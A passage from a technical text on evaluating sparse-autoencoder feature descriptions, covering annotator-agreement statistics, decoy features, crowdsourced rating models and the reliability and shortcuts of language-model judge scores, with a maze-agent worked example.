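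Agreement may be low even for a meaningful feature if people lack the concept it represents. Suppose a maze feature is active whenever the two shortest routes to the nearest key differ by at most two steps. This rule is precise and could matter to the agent, but few people would discover it by looking at 20 pictures. Expertise also matters, since most people couldn't name the feature that Jedryszek and Crook found for a short motif in kinases, but a biochemist might.

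Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can put its meaning into a few words, as long as people can tell which inputs activate it. An intruder test can detect this kind of interpretability, but it would still miss the rule about routes, because people don't see route lengths at a glance.

Human labels are therefore appropriate for testing whether people can understand a feature from examples, but they are weak evidence about whether the network has a consistent concept. In the maze, researchers can test for a consistent concept directly by writing the proposed rule as a program, running it on all 10,000 states and comparing its output with the activations. The rule about routes could have a correlation near 1 with the activations even if no annotator had thought of it.

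## What a small group of annotators can and cannot show

Researchers can test a label with a program only if they can turn the label into an exact rule. Otherwise they have to ask people, and many studies ask only two or three, who are sometimes the researchers themselves. Agreement scores from so few people can look precise and still be weak evidence of how other people would interpret the same features.

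### Features and people are separate samples

Suppose three annotators each look at 40 maze features with proposed labels, and on average they accept about 80% of the labels. Another 40 features would have given a different figure, because some features are clearer than others. So would another three people, because some people accept labels more readily than others. If researchers draw $n$ features and $m$ annotators at random, and every annotator judges every feature, the standard error of the acceptance rate is

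$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ measures how much features differ in how acceptable their labels are, and $\sigma_a$ measures how much annotators differ in how often they accept labels. The remaining variation, $\sigma_e$, covers cases such as one person misreading one picture. With values of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.3, the formula gives:

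| Features | Annotators | Answers collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.060 |
| 40 | 12 | 480 | 0.051 |

With three annotators, adding features cannot bring the error below 0.058, because the middle term doesn't depend on $n$. Adding nine annotators reduces the error more than adding 360 features does, and requires fewer than half as many answers.

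### What three votes can show

Suppose all three annotators accept the label "key visible". The 95% lower bound on the share of similar people who would accept it is then 0.37, so most of them could still reject it. For $n$ unanimous annotators the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, by the same calculation as for a feature that matches in every other training run. It is 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.86 for twenty.

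A single dissenting vote also matters more in a small group. One dissent among three annotators reduces the lower bound from 0.37 to 0.14, while one among 20 reduces it only from 0.86 to 0.78.

Small groups often agree by luck. If three annotators choose at random between two equally likely categories, they all agree a quarter of the time, or on about 10 of 40 features. If each says "clear" 80% of the time regardless of the feature, they all agree on 52% of features. A study that keeps only the features on which all three agree can therefore keep many of them even if the annotators can't tell clear features from unclear ones.

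Three annotators form three pairs, but the pairs' agreement rates are not independent. When two annotators give different yes-or-no answers, the third must agree with one of them. If Ana agrees with Ben on 90% of features and with Carla on 90%, Ben and Carla must agree on at least 80%.

Resampling the annotators doesn't solve the problem. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws three people from the original three, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Suppose kappa is 0.8 for Ana and Ben and 0.4 for each of them with Carla, and the calculation leaves out comparisons of a person with themselves. On average, one draw in nine contains the same person three times and gives no kappa. The others give 0.8, 0.4 or the overall mean of 0.53. The resulting interval describes only these three people, so it can't show whether Carla is unusual or whether most people would agree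 with her.

### Intervals for one pair of annotators

Two annotators provide only one kappa, so researchers can't observe how kappa varies between pairs. The interval that studies usually report comes from a standard error such as

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of features, and $p_o$ and $p_e$ are again the observed and chance agreement. The number of annotators doesn't appear. The interval covers the variation that would occur if the same two people labelled new sets of similar features.

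This interval can be narrow and still miss the average kappa over all pairs of annotators. Suppose 70% of people sort maze features by the objects in view and 30% by where the agent could go next. Two people with the same habit have a kappa of 0.8, and two with different habits have a kappa of 0.3. A random pair shares a habit 58% of the time, so the average kappa over all pairs is 0.59. With 500 features split evenly between two categories, the interval would be about 0.75 to 0.85 for a pair with the same habit and 0.22 to 0.38 for a pair with different habits, and neither contains the average.

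#### Two researchers and 40 features

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that interprets each SAE feature of a language model in two ways, by the inputs that activate it and by the words it makes more likely. The paper then classifies how the two interpretations relate. They are "Equivalent" if they express the same concept, a "Shift" if they express different concepts and the evidence supports a link between them, and a "Break" if the evidence doesn't establish a link. For example, a feature that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations is a Shift.

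Two researchers with experience in SAE interpretability independently checked 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They rated each explanation of the link for plausibility from 1 to 5 and chose one of the three relation labels.

The two annotators agreed well about plausibility. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865, and they agreed on whether an explanation deserved at least a 4 for 37 of the 40 features. One agreed with the system's pass decisions on 38 features and the other on 37. But the sample was chosen to include features with low, middle and high system scores, which makes it easier to rank features consistently than in a random sample where most explanations are fairly good.

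They agreed less often on the relation label, choosing the same one for 28 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576. Liu and colleagues call this agreement substantial, although the scale of Landis and Koch would place it in the "moderate" range. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.29 and a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{1-0.29}\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{40}} \approx 0.10$$

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.78. This covers only the choice of features.

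The same figures also show that the disagreement was one-sided. If both researchers had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least one third. It was 0.29, so their proportions differed. The published percentages are possible only if one researcher used one label for exactly 12 more features than the other did. For example, the first could have used the three labels 20, 7 and 13 times, and the second 8, 18 and 14 times. Since they disagreed on 12 features, the same researcher must have chosen that label in every disagreement. In 11 of the 12 cases, the other researcher chose the same alternative.

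This pattern suggests that the two researchers drew the line between two categories in different places rather than making scattered mistakes. For example, one feature responds to "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". The study classifies it as a Shift, but another reader might well consider that link too weak. A third annotator could have sided with either researcher, so we cannot tell which of them was closer to the usual judgement.

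The difference could affect a main result of the study, that 70.7% of 215 features have non-equivalent ends. The researchers got this figure by reviewing classifications made with the help of a language model. The share of non-equivalent features in the sample of 40 would depend heavily on who did the labelling if the two annotators differed over Equivalent and Shift, but it would hardly change if they differed over Shift and Break, since both count as non-equivalent.

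#### Two students and 500 features

A study can sample far more features and still depend on two people. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had GPT-4 sort SAE features into five types, such as semantic and syntactic. Two paid graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features from each layer, 100 of each type.

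They report a kappa of 0.81. With 500 features and five equally common types, the interval would be about 0.77 to 0.85, a fifth as wide as for the 40 features. Kappa was only 0.58 for the leftover category "other". The larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of agreement for this check, but it still does not measure variation between people. Two students of literature or neuroscience might have separated "semantic" from "lexical" features differently.

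### Biases that no interval shows

All these calculations assume that researchers choose features and annotators at random and that annotators answer independently. Otherwise, the whole interval can be shifted away from the true value.

Annotators with shared training agree more often, because people who have looked at many SAE features know the common kinds and their usual names. If the two people who built the maze both call a small yellow shape a "key", they may be relying on their knowledge of the game's source code as much as on the pictures. Their agreement supports the claim that specialists interpret the feature in the same way, but newcomers might call it a "yellow object". Asking ten more people from the same laboratory would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

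Annotators may also know what the researchers hope to find. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how features for grammatical agreement change while a language model trains. They used crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that learns one set of features for several stages of training. They concluded that features for particular words and word endings give way to features for broader grammatical categories.

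The researchers wrote the feature descriptions themselves, which could have biased this conclusion. An annotator who knows that a feature matters only late in training may describe it as "plural nouns", but call a similar early feature "words ending in -ists". To prevent this, Bayazit and colleagues hid the scores showing when each feature mattered. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translators and had at least one native speaker verify the result.

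This blinding addressed the most obvious risk, but others remained. The features came from lists of the ten with the largest effects on agreement tasks, so an annotator who knew this had reason to look for grammar. The researchers acknowledge that the annotation was partly subjective, and they published their annotations, so others can describe the same features and compare.

Choosing features by hand can change the acceptance rate more than any of this. Suppose 100 of the 512 maze features are clear, and annotators accept the labels of 95% of these and 40% of the rest. A study of 40 clear features would find an acceptance rate of about 95%, while a random sample of all 512 would give about 51%. Selecting features for their effect on behaviour is reasonable if the study is about those features, but the result doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

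Agreement scores also become meaningless if they are calculated after annotators settle their differences. Suppose two people sort 40 features into two equally common categories and agree on 28, which gives a kappa of 0.40. They then discuss the other 12 and agree on nine of them. Kappa rises to 0.85 and its confidence interval narrows, although the features are no clearer. Discussion is a good way to produce final labels, but the agreement score should come from the first, independent answers. Annotators can still practise together and write guidelines, as long as they then measure agreement on features they haven't discussed.

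Two annotators who see the same plausible proposed label may both accept it, even if they would have chosen different names on their own. Their agreement then shows only that they find the label acceptable, not that people would arrive at it independently.

### More people, with fewer features each

Researchers can often include more annotators without collecting more answers. Suppose they can collect 480 answers about 120 features. Four annotators could each judge all 120, or twelve annotators could each judge 40, with four assigned to each feature. With the same values of $\sigma$ as before, the standard error is 0.057 with four annotators and 0.039 with twelve.

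The subsets have to overlap so that the researchers can separate differences between annotators from differences between features. If one person labels only easy features and another only hard ones, the first will seem more generous. With random assignment, any two of the twelve annotators share about 11 features on average. That is too few to estimate kappa precisely for each pair, but Krippendorff's alpha can combine all the answers even though most annotators skip most features.

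A statistical model can then estimate how generous each annotator is. One common choice is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \mu + f_i + a_j$$

where $\mu$ sets the overall level, $f_i$ is how clear feature $i$ is and $a_j$ is how readily annotator $j$ accepts labels. With $\mu = 1$ and a feature of average clarity, an average annotator accepts the label 73% of the time, one with $a_j = 1$ accepts it 88% of the time, and one with $a_j = -1$ only 50%. The model can adjust a feature's score if it happened to get strict annotators. It can't detect a misreading that all annotators share, because it would treat that as part of the feature's clarity.

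Fitting the model also requires enough annotators to estimate how much they vary. Even if the values of $a_j$ followed a normal distribution and researchers could measure each one perfectly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation with three annotators would run from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With twelve, it would run from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed value. An estimate of the variation between annotators is therefore hardly usable when the model is fitted to only three people.

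Some groups have used many more than two or three annotators. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three large-scale studies of neurons and features from dictionary methods such as SAEs. They note that few studies have used human participants to compare the two directly.

### Blinding and decoy features

Blinding means withholding information that could influence the annotators' answers. In the maze example, they shouldn't know which run a feature came from, how stable it is, whether it correlates with an action, or which result the researchers expect. The person who prepares the pictures should choose them by a fixed rule, because picking the clearest examples would reveal the intended label.

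Decoys test whether annotators see patterns where none should exist. Researchers can mix in random directions, features of an SAE trained on an untrained network, or real features with labels taken from other features, and each kind tests something different. Pictures from a random direction may well resemble one another, as the sentences did in the BERT study. Swapped labels test whether people notice that a label doesn't fit.

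Decoys also correct for differences in how readily annotators accept labels. Suppose three annotators accept 95%, 80% and 60% of the real labels, and 75%, 60% and 40% of the borrowed ones. Each accepts real labels 20 percentage points more often than borrowed ones. This difference is a better measure than their average acceptance rate of 78% for real labels, because much of that average reflects a willingness to accept any label.

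Researchers need enough decoys to measure how much more often annotators accept real labels than decoys. If one annotator accepts 34 of 40 real labels and 30 of 40 decoys, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27.

### Getting more from noisy ratings

Crowdsourcing platforms make it easy to recruit many workers, but the workers make mistakes. Their mistakes matter most for labels that apply to few inputs. Suppose a key is visible in 100 of 10,000 states, and a worker answers the question "Is a key visible?" wrongly 13% of the time. The worker correctly marks 87 states with a key and wrongly marks 1,287 states without one, so only 6% of the marked states contain a key.

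Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, who also tested metrics for neuron explanations, developed a cheaper way to deal with this in *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026). They wanted to estimate how well a neuron's activations correlate with the presence of its labeled concept across a whole image collection. Workers only had to mark the images that contained the concept.

The first part of the method chooses which images to show. A random sample of 90 images has a 9% chance of including a concept that appears in one image per thousand. The researchers therefore use a vision model to predict which images contain the concept, and favour images whose prediction and neuron activation together contribute most to the correlation. To avoid biasing the estimate, they then give images less weight the more likely they were to be chosen, so an image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be at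 random counts a tenth as much.

The second part combines the ratings using Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone rates it, and each worker errs independently with probability $\eta$, then after $y$ "yes" and $n$ "no" answers the odds are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

With $\pi = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.13$, three "yes" answers raise the probability to 0.75, but two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it to only 0.06. A majority vote would count both as "yes". The second probability is low because the concept is so rare that two workers are more likely to have wrongly answered "yes" than one worker is to have missed a concept that was present.

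Oikarinen and colleagues report that choosing the images this way reduced the number needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13, and combining the ratings this way reduced the number needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods reduced the cost by a factor of about 40.

An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), describes the test with real workers. The researchers chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers rate each of 300 images. About 13% of the workers' answers were wrong, judged by the labels in the image collection. The error rate is probably higher for vague labels. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is less plausible when a picture is ambiguous and many people misread it in the same way.

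The prior probability $\pi$ can also affect the result. In the best-performing variant, it came from the vision model, so the final score combined human and machine judgements. For one image network in the earlier version, the best explanation method's average correlation, computed from the same ratings, was 0.15 when $\pi$ was equal for all images and 0.24 when it came from the model. The method ranked first with both priors, so the comparison between methods was more reliable than the scores.

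This approach measures whether a given label matches the activations, but not whether people would come up with it themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge. In the maze, the game records where the keys are, so researchers need people to suggest and interpret labels, but not to mark 10,000 pictures.

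### What two people can establish

Two people can provide strong evidence when the task has a right answer. If each of them finds the intruder in 16 of 20 trials for one feature, with five pictures per trial, luck is not a plausible explanation, because guessing would give about four. Twenty trials each are enough to show that both people can recognise the feature's pattern, but two people are too few to show how many others could.

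Predicting an agent's behaviour is another task of this kind. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use simple models such as decision trees to approximate the policies of agents that play Atari games. In their human study, participants use the simple model to predict an agent's next action, and rate how much they trust the agent. Researchers can check each prediction, so even one participant's score is informative. Trust ratings have no correct answer, and ratings from two participants would show little about how much people in general trust the agent.

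Two annotators can also disprove a strong claim, such as that the meanings of a set of features are obvious. If two people who know the subject label 40 features independently and disagree about 12, the claim is wrong for at least those 12. Showing that nearly everyone would agree takes many more people.

A small check can be enough if the main conclusion doesn't depend on every label being right. In the brain study by Guo and colleagues, the annotators reclassified 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. The semantic features had predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.285. Without the reclassified features, the correlation was still 0.274, compared with 0.198 for an equal number of random features. Two annotators can't determine the exact error rate for all possible readers, but they found enough questionable labels to test whether these changed the result.

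For the 40 relation labels, a two-person study can report that "two SAE researchers, working independently, chose the same label for 28 of 40 features". It can also report the kappa of 0.58 and its interval, with a note that the interval applies only to this pair of annotators and to features selected in the same way. It can't show that people in general, or even SAE researchers in general, agree on the labels. Publishing both sets of answers for each feature would let others see which labels the two researchers confused and add more annotators.

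## Language models in place of human annotators

People can label a few hundred features, but a single SAE for a large language model can have 131,000. At five minutes each, describing them all would take one person about 10,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a language model could describe a million features for $200. Many studies therefore use one language model to describe the features and the same model or another to judge the descriptions.

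### The detection score

Paulo and colleagues recorded feature activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, a language model called the explainer read 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a description. The judge then received this description and other, unmarked passages, and decided which passages should activate the feature.

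The detection score is the share of correct decisions, averaged over the two kinds of passage:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, sampling the activating ones evenly across the feature's activation range. The median score for one large SAE was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions and an average of 0.5 for guessing.

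The test needs a fixed number of activating passages because most features are rare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no activating token. On such a sample, a judge that always answered "no" would be right every time, regardless of the description.

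Even with equal numbers of active and inactive states, the test can be too easy. One feature in the maze example is active only in the 500 states with a key on the agent's right, but annotators gave it the broader label "key visible". A judge that can read pictures would accept all the active states. It would also wrongly accept about 16% of the inactive states, because 1,500 of those 9,500 also show a key. The label would score 0.92. If every inactive picture in the test showed a key somewhere else, the same label would score 0.5. Paulo and colleagues point out the same weakness in text. Random passages seldom contain the word a feature responds to, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

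The score also depends on which passages the explainer reads. For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a description of buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74. Passages from the whole activation range added words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a clear description about food (0.89), while the broader sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles (0.54).

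### Simulation, the older test

Before detection, the usual test was simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. The judge reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Suppose the activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0. If the judge predicts 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. If it swaps the 8 and the 2, the correlation is 0. Detection would count the passage as correct in both cases, because the judge only has to say whether the feature is active somewhere in it.

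Simulation is also more expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the language model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge would cost $588 for detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. Fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, costs about as much as detection, but its scores are closer to those from simulation. Across 800 descriptions, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing and 0.44 with detection. Scores for a single feature can still differ widely. A description about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise an address but not the part of it that activated the feature.

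### Checking the judge against people

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human opinion. People rated on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted individual passages, with 700 passages in total. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. With 81 descriptions, the 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.43 to 0.72, so the order of the three is uncertain.

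In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the judge more directly. They had developed a training method that discourages SAEs from splitting one concept between several features, and used GPT-5-mini to judge the results. Three annotators from their university did the whole task themselves for 30 features. For each feature, they read 15 activating texts, wrote their own description and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature, so each annotator made 450 predictions.

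The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's in 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of cases, an average of 97.3%. But their feature scores had correlations of only 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 with the judge's, an average of 0.74.

Both results can hold because the match rate compares single predictions, while the correlation compares the scores of whole features. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 differences among 450 predictions. Suppose these fall on 12 different features, and the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, measured in texts. The correlation is then

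$$r = 1 - \frac{12/30}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.88, so that most features get between 13 and 15 texts right, $r$ is 0.74. If $\sigma$ is 2, the same 12 differences give an $r$ of 0.95. The SAEs in the study had average scores of 0.88 to 0.92, which leaves little room for feature scores to differ. The judge is therefore a good substitute for these annotators for predicting individual texts, but a weaker one for ranking features that all score well.

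Even when the match rate is high, the judge and the annotators can also both be wrong. The two kinds of SAE in the user study had average scores of about 0.92, so the judge was wrong in about 8% of cases. If the 30 features were typical, the annotators disagreed with the judge on at most a third of those mistakes and made the rest themselves. They wrote their own descriptions, but from the same kind of evidence as the explainer, a list of the strongest examples.

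Any judge that researchers validate against three people is subject to the uncertainty of that small sample. If the three correlations came from a random sample of similar people, the 95% interval for the average correlation would run from about 0.46 to the maximum of 1. The study doesn't report how well the annotators agreed with one another. If they all saw the same texts, any two of them must have given the same prediction in at least 94% of cases, but their scores could still have ranked the features differently.

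Jin, Wang and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5. Its scores correlated with those of GPT-5-mini at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE, and ranked the five types in the same order. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model, but two models from the same company may share biases.

### How much the set-up changes the score

A feature's score can change with the rest of the set-up even when the judge stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this for about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using Gemini Flash as the judge throughout. It compared four collections of text, five random draws of activating examples, two explainers and three paraphrases of each description.

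They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the set-up changes, and around 0 if scores differ as much within a feature as between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table lists the values for Pythia first and Apertus second.

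| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Detection and simulation scores hardly depended on the wording, but both depended heavily on which examples were drawn. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed this variation. For both scores, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped about as little as expected by chance.

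The researchers then compared these choices with a fifth source of variation, the type of SAE. For detection on Pythia, the collection of text accounted for 60% of the variance from the five sources, the draw for 20% and the type of SAE for 1%. On Apertus, the figures were 46%, 17% and 15%. A small difference in score between two papers' SAEs could therefore come entirely from the texts they used.

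Some of this variation reflects real differences between the four collections. One was computer code, where a feature for legal language should score differently. Short tests probably explain another part, since each detection score came from at most ten activating texts and ten others. A judge that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 0.09 on 20 texts, and the standard deviation of detection scores between Pythia features was only 0.05 to 0.14. With the 200 passages that Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error would be 0.03.

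The average simulation score over about 240 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw of examples and −0.12 in another. If the draws had differed only in which examples each feature got, the average should have changed by only a few hundredths. Something that affected all features at once probably changed too, so the low reliability of simulation may be partly specific to this experiment.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before comparing SAEs. They would treat it as a warning if the ICC were below 0.5 or if the top-feature lists overlapped less than twice as much as chance predicts.

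### High scores without reading the description

Repeating the scoring can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws in the test data of Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their descriptions and scores. The software that builds its fuzzing tests marks an average of 3.6 tokens in texts that don't activate the feature and 1.9 in texts that do, so someone could get most answers right by counting marks.

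Chen tested a rule that does this on 500 features of GPT-2. The rule was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts of each test, and answered "no" for any text with that many marks. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of text as in the detection score, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. A second rule, which used only the marks in the texts it was shown, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive in 27 tests on another model, Gemma.

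Simulation has a similar weakness on this site. Most stored texts are 17 tokens long, and the software centres them on the strongest activation, so 91% of the activating texts peak on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others, without using the descriptions, gives an average correlation of 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B, which read the descriptions, reached only 0.39 on 49 of these features.

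A rule's success doesn't prove that the judges use the same shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.50, but that of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on the position of the marks. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, although such texts may also be harder to judge. Chen found no proof that the shortcuts change which features or SAEs rank highest. The study therefore casts more doubt on the level of a score, such as 0.84, than on published rankings.

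Detection avoids the counting problem when the judge sees the texts without marks, but the judge can still use shortcuts in the content, as the Boltz-1 judge did when it relied mostly on amino acid identity. A general safeguard is a null control, in which the judge receives another feature's description. Chen ran this control with a commercial model called Jev, on texts cut at random positions. The average simulation score was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so in this case the score depended on the content of the descriptions.

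### Experts who scored below the software

If the score measures the quality of a description, careful experts should score well. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this on 27 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote descriptions after trying out their own texts and amplifying the features to see the effect. The study compared these with descriptions from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, and from an AI agent that could run similar experiments. The experts averaged a detection score of 58%, compared with 81% for the agent and 85% for Delphi. The experts had the best overall score on only one feature.

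An experiment by Paulo and colleagues suggests that people describe features at least as well as language models do. Human descriptions of 100 features had a median detection score of 0.74, the same as descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B. On simulation, the human descriptions scored higher, with 0.36 compared with 0.29.

The other explanation is that the score depends on more than the quality of the description. The experts had instructions to cover unusual cases, state clear limits and mention effects on the output. For one feature, Delphi wrote only that it responds to the phrase "so far", and scored 97.5%. The expert added "thus far" and "to date", specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, and scored 59%. Covering rare cases raises the score very little, because a description that misses 5% of the activating texts and is otherwise perfect still scores 97.5%. But each added condition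 gives the judge another chance to misapply the description.

Descriptions of a feature's effects can score poorly for a different reason: the judge has to recognise inputs, and a description of the output helps little with that, even if it is correct. An expert described another feature as preparing the model to produce words related to applications. This description scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are easier to explain by their effects.

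Other details also suggest that the way the judge applied the descriptions affected the scores. A third score compares a small model's numerical summaries of the description and the texts. On this score, the experts nearly matched the agent and Delphi, with 86% compared to 87.5%. One expert description had a detection score of 30.5%, whereas an uninformative description should score about 50%, so the judge seems to have applied this one in reverse. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the automated descriptions and judged all the descriptions, so it may have favoured its own style.

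Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features limit the scores, because many have no short description that covers all their activity. That could explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but not why the experts scored more than 20 points below both. The second explanation fits the evidence better, though the study covered only 27 features and no independent readers confirmed that the experts' descriptions were more accurate. A direct test would have people predict the activations from both kinds of description, with enough rare cases for the added detail to affect the results.

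With such a score as its target, the agent tested four hypotheses about one feature and then tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

### Using a judge and people together

A language model can judge every feature of an SAE using the same instructions, and researchers can repeat the assessment whenever they change the SAE. The standard stays roughly constant as long as the model and prompt do, but a model can become unavailable. Chen could not retest Gemini 2.0 Flash for this reason and had to use another model.

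More answers from one judge don't add independent opinions. A single judge counts as $m = 1$ in the formula for the standard error with $n$ features and $m$ annotators, even if it assesses 100,000 features. If judges differ in how readily they accept labels as much as the annotators in that example did ($\sigma_a = 0.1$), the standard error can't fall below 0.1.

A detection score also measures only whether a description helps one model predict activations, not whether people share a meaning. In the maze, a judge could assess all 512 labels while people assess a random sample of 40, including labels that the judge rejected. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of all the labels and 78% of those in the sample, but people accept only 65% of the sample. The judge's rate in the sample is 13 points too high, so we estimate that people would accept 80 − 13 = 67% of the whole dictionary. The judge's answers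 for the other 472 features make this estimate more precise if its decisions tend to match people's, but the 13-point correction still depends on which people took part.

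## Reading the scores together

When a feature scores high on one of the three measures and low on another, researchers have to decide which claims about it are still supported and which test to run next.

### Four features from the maze

Suppose researchers score four features from the first of the five maze runs. A feature has a match in another run if its top-activating set overlaps with that of a feature in the other run more than it would with shuffled episodes. The correlation score is the strongest of the feature's four correlations with the agent's moves, measured on episodes not used to choose the features. Twelve annotators independently pick a name for each feature from a long list that includes "no clear meaning".

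| Feature | Other runs with a match | Strongest correlation with a move | Annotators who picked the most common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Key on the right" | 4 of 4 | 0.55 | 11 of 12 |
| "Blue walls" | 4 of 4 | 0.02 | 12 of 12 |
| No agreed name | 0 of 4 | 0.48 | 3 of 12 |
| "Door ahead" | 0 of 4 | 0.40 | 11 of 12 |

The scores for "key on the right" support all three claims, but the agent could still be following open passages that usually lead to keys. The next step is to ablate the feature, then move the key without changing the passages.

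"Blue walls" probably recurs because every agent sees the same pictures. The agent could still use wall colour even though the feature's correlation with actions is near zero. For example, it might turn left at blue walls in half the mazes and right in the other half. To test this, researchers can recolour the walls in the probe states and measure how much the action probabilities change. If they barely change, wall colour has little effect on the agent's behaviour in these mazes, though the label may well be correct.

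The nameless feature could be an accidental mixture, such as "key on the left" with "dead end on the right". It could also represent a decision to go left, which annotators would struggle to recognise from pictures. As a next test, researchers can retrain the SAE on the same agent, which takes little compute. If the feature disappears, they can check whether a group of features in the new SAE covers the same directions. If it reappears, they can amplify it and describe what the agent does. Even without a name, the feature may help to predict this agent's moves.

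The "door ahead" feature supports a claim about one agent, which is enough if the question is how that agent works. The other agents may lack a matching feature because they don't represent doors, or because their SAEs split doors between several features. Since the game records where the doors are, researchers can train a simple classifier to detect a door ahead from the other agents' activations. If it does much better than the same classifier trained on an untrained agent's activations, the other agents have learned to represent doors and their SAEs have failed to isolate them.

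### Combining the scores into one number

A single number makes it easy to rank hundreds of features and decide which to examine first. A formula fixed in advance also stops researchers from reporting whichever score favours their method.

The difficulty is choosing the formula, because nothing in the data determines which weights are right. Converting each column of the maze table to a fraction and averaging them gives 0.82 for "key on the right", 0.67 for "blue walls", 0.44 for "door ahead" and 0.24 for the nameless feature. "Blue walls" comes second, although there is no evidence that it affects behaviour. If the correlation counted for 60% and the other scores for 20% each, "door ahead" would rank above it.

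Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, proposed a composite for single neurons called InterpScore. It is the plain average of four parts:

$$\text{InterpScore} = \tfrac{1}{4}(S + C + R + H)$$

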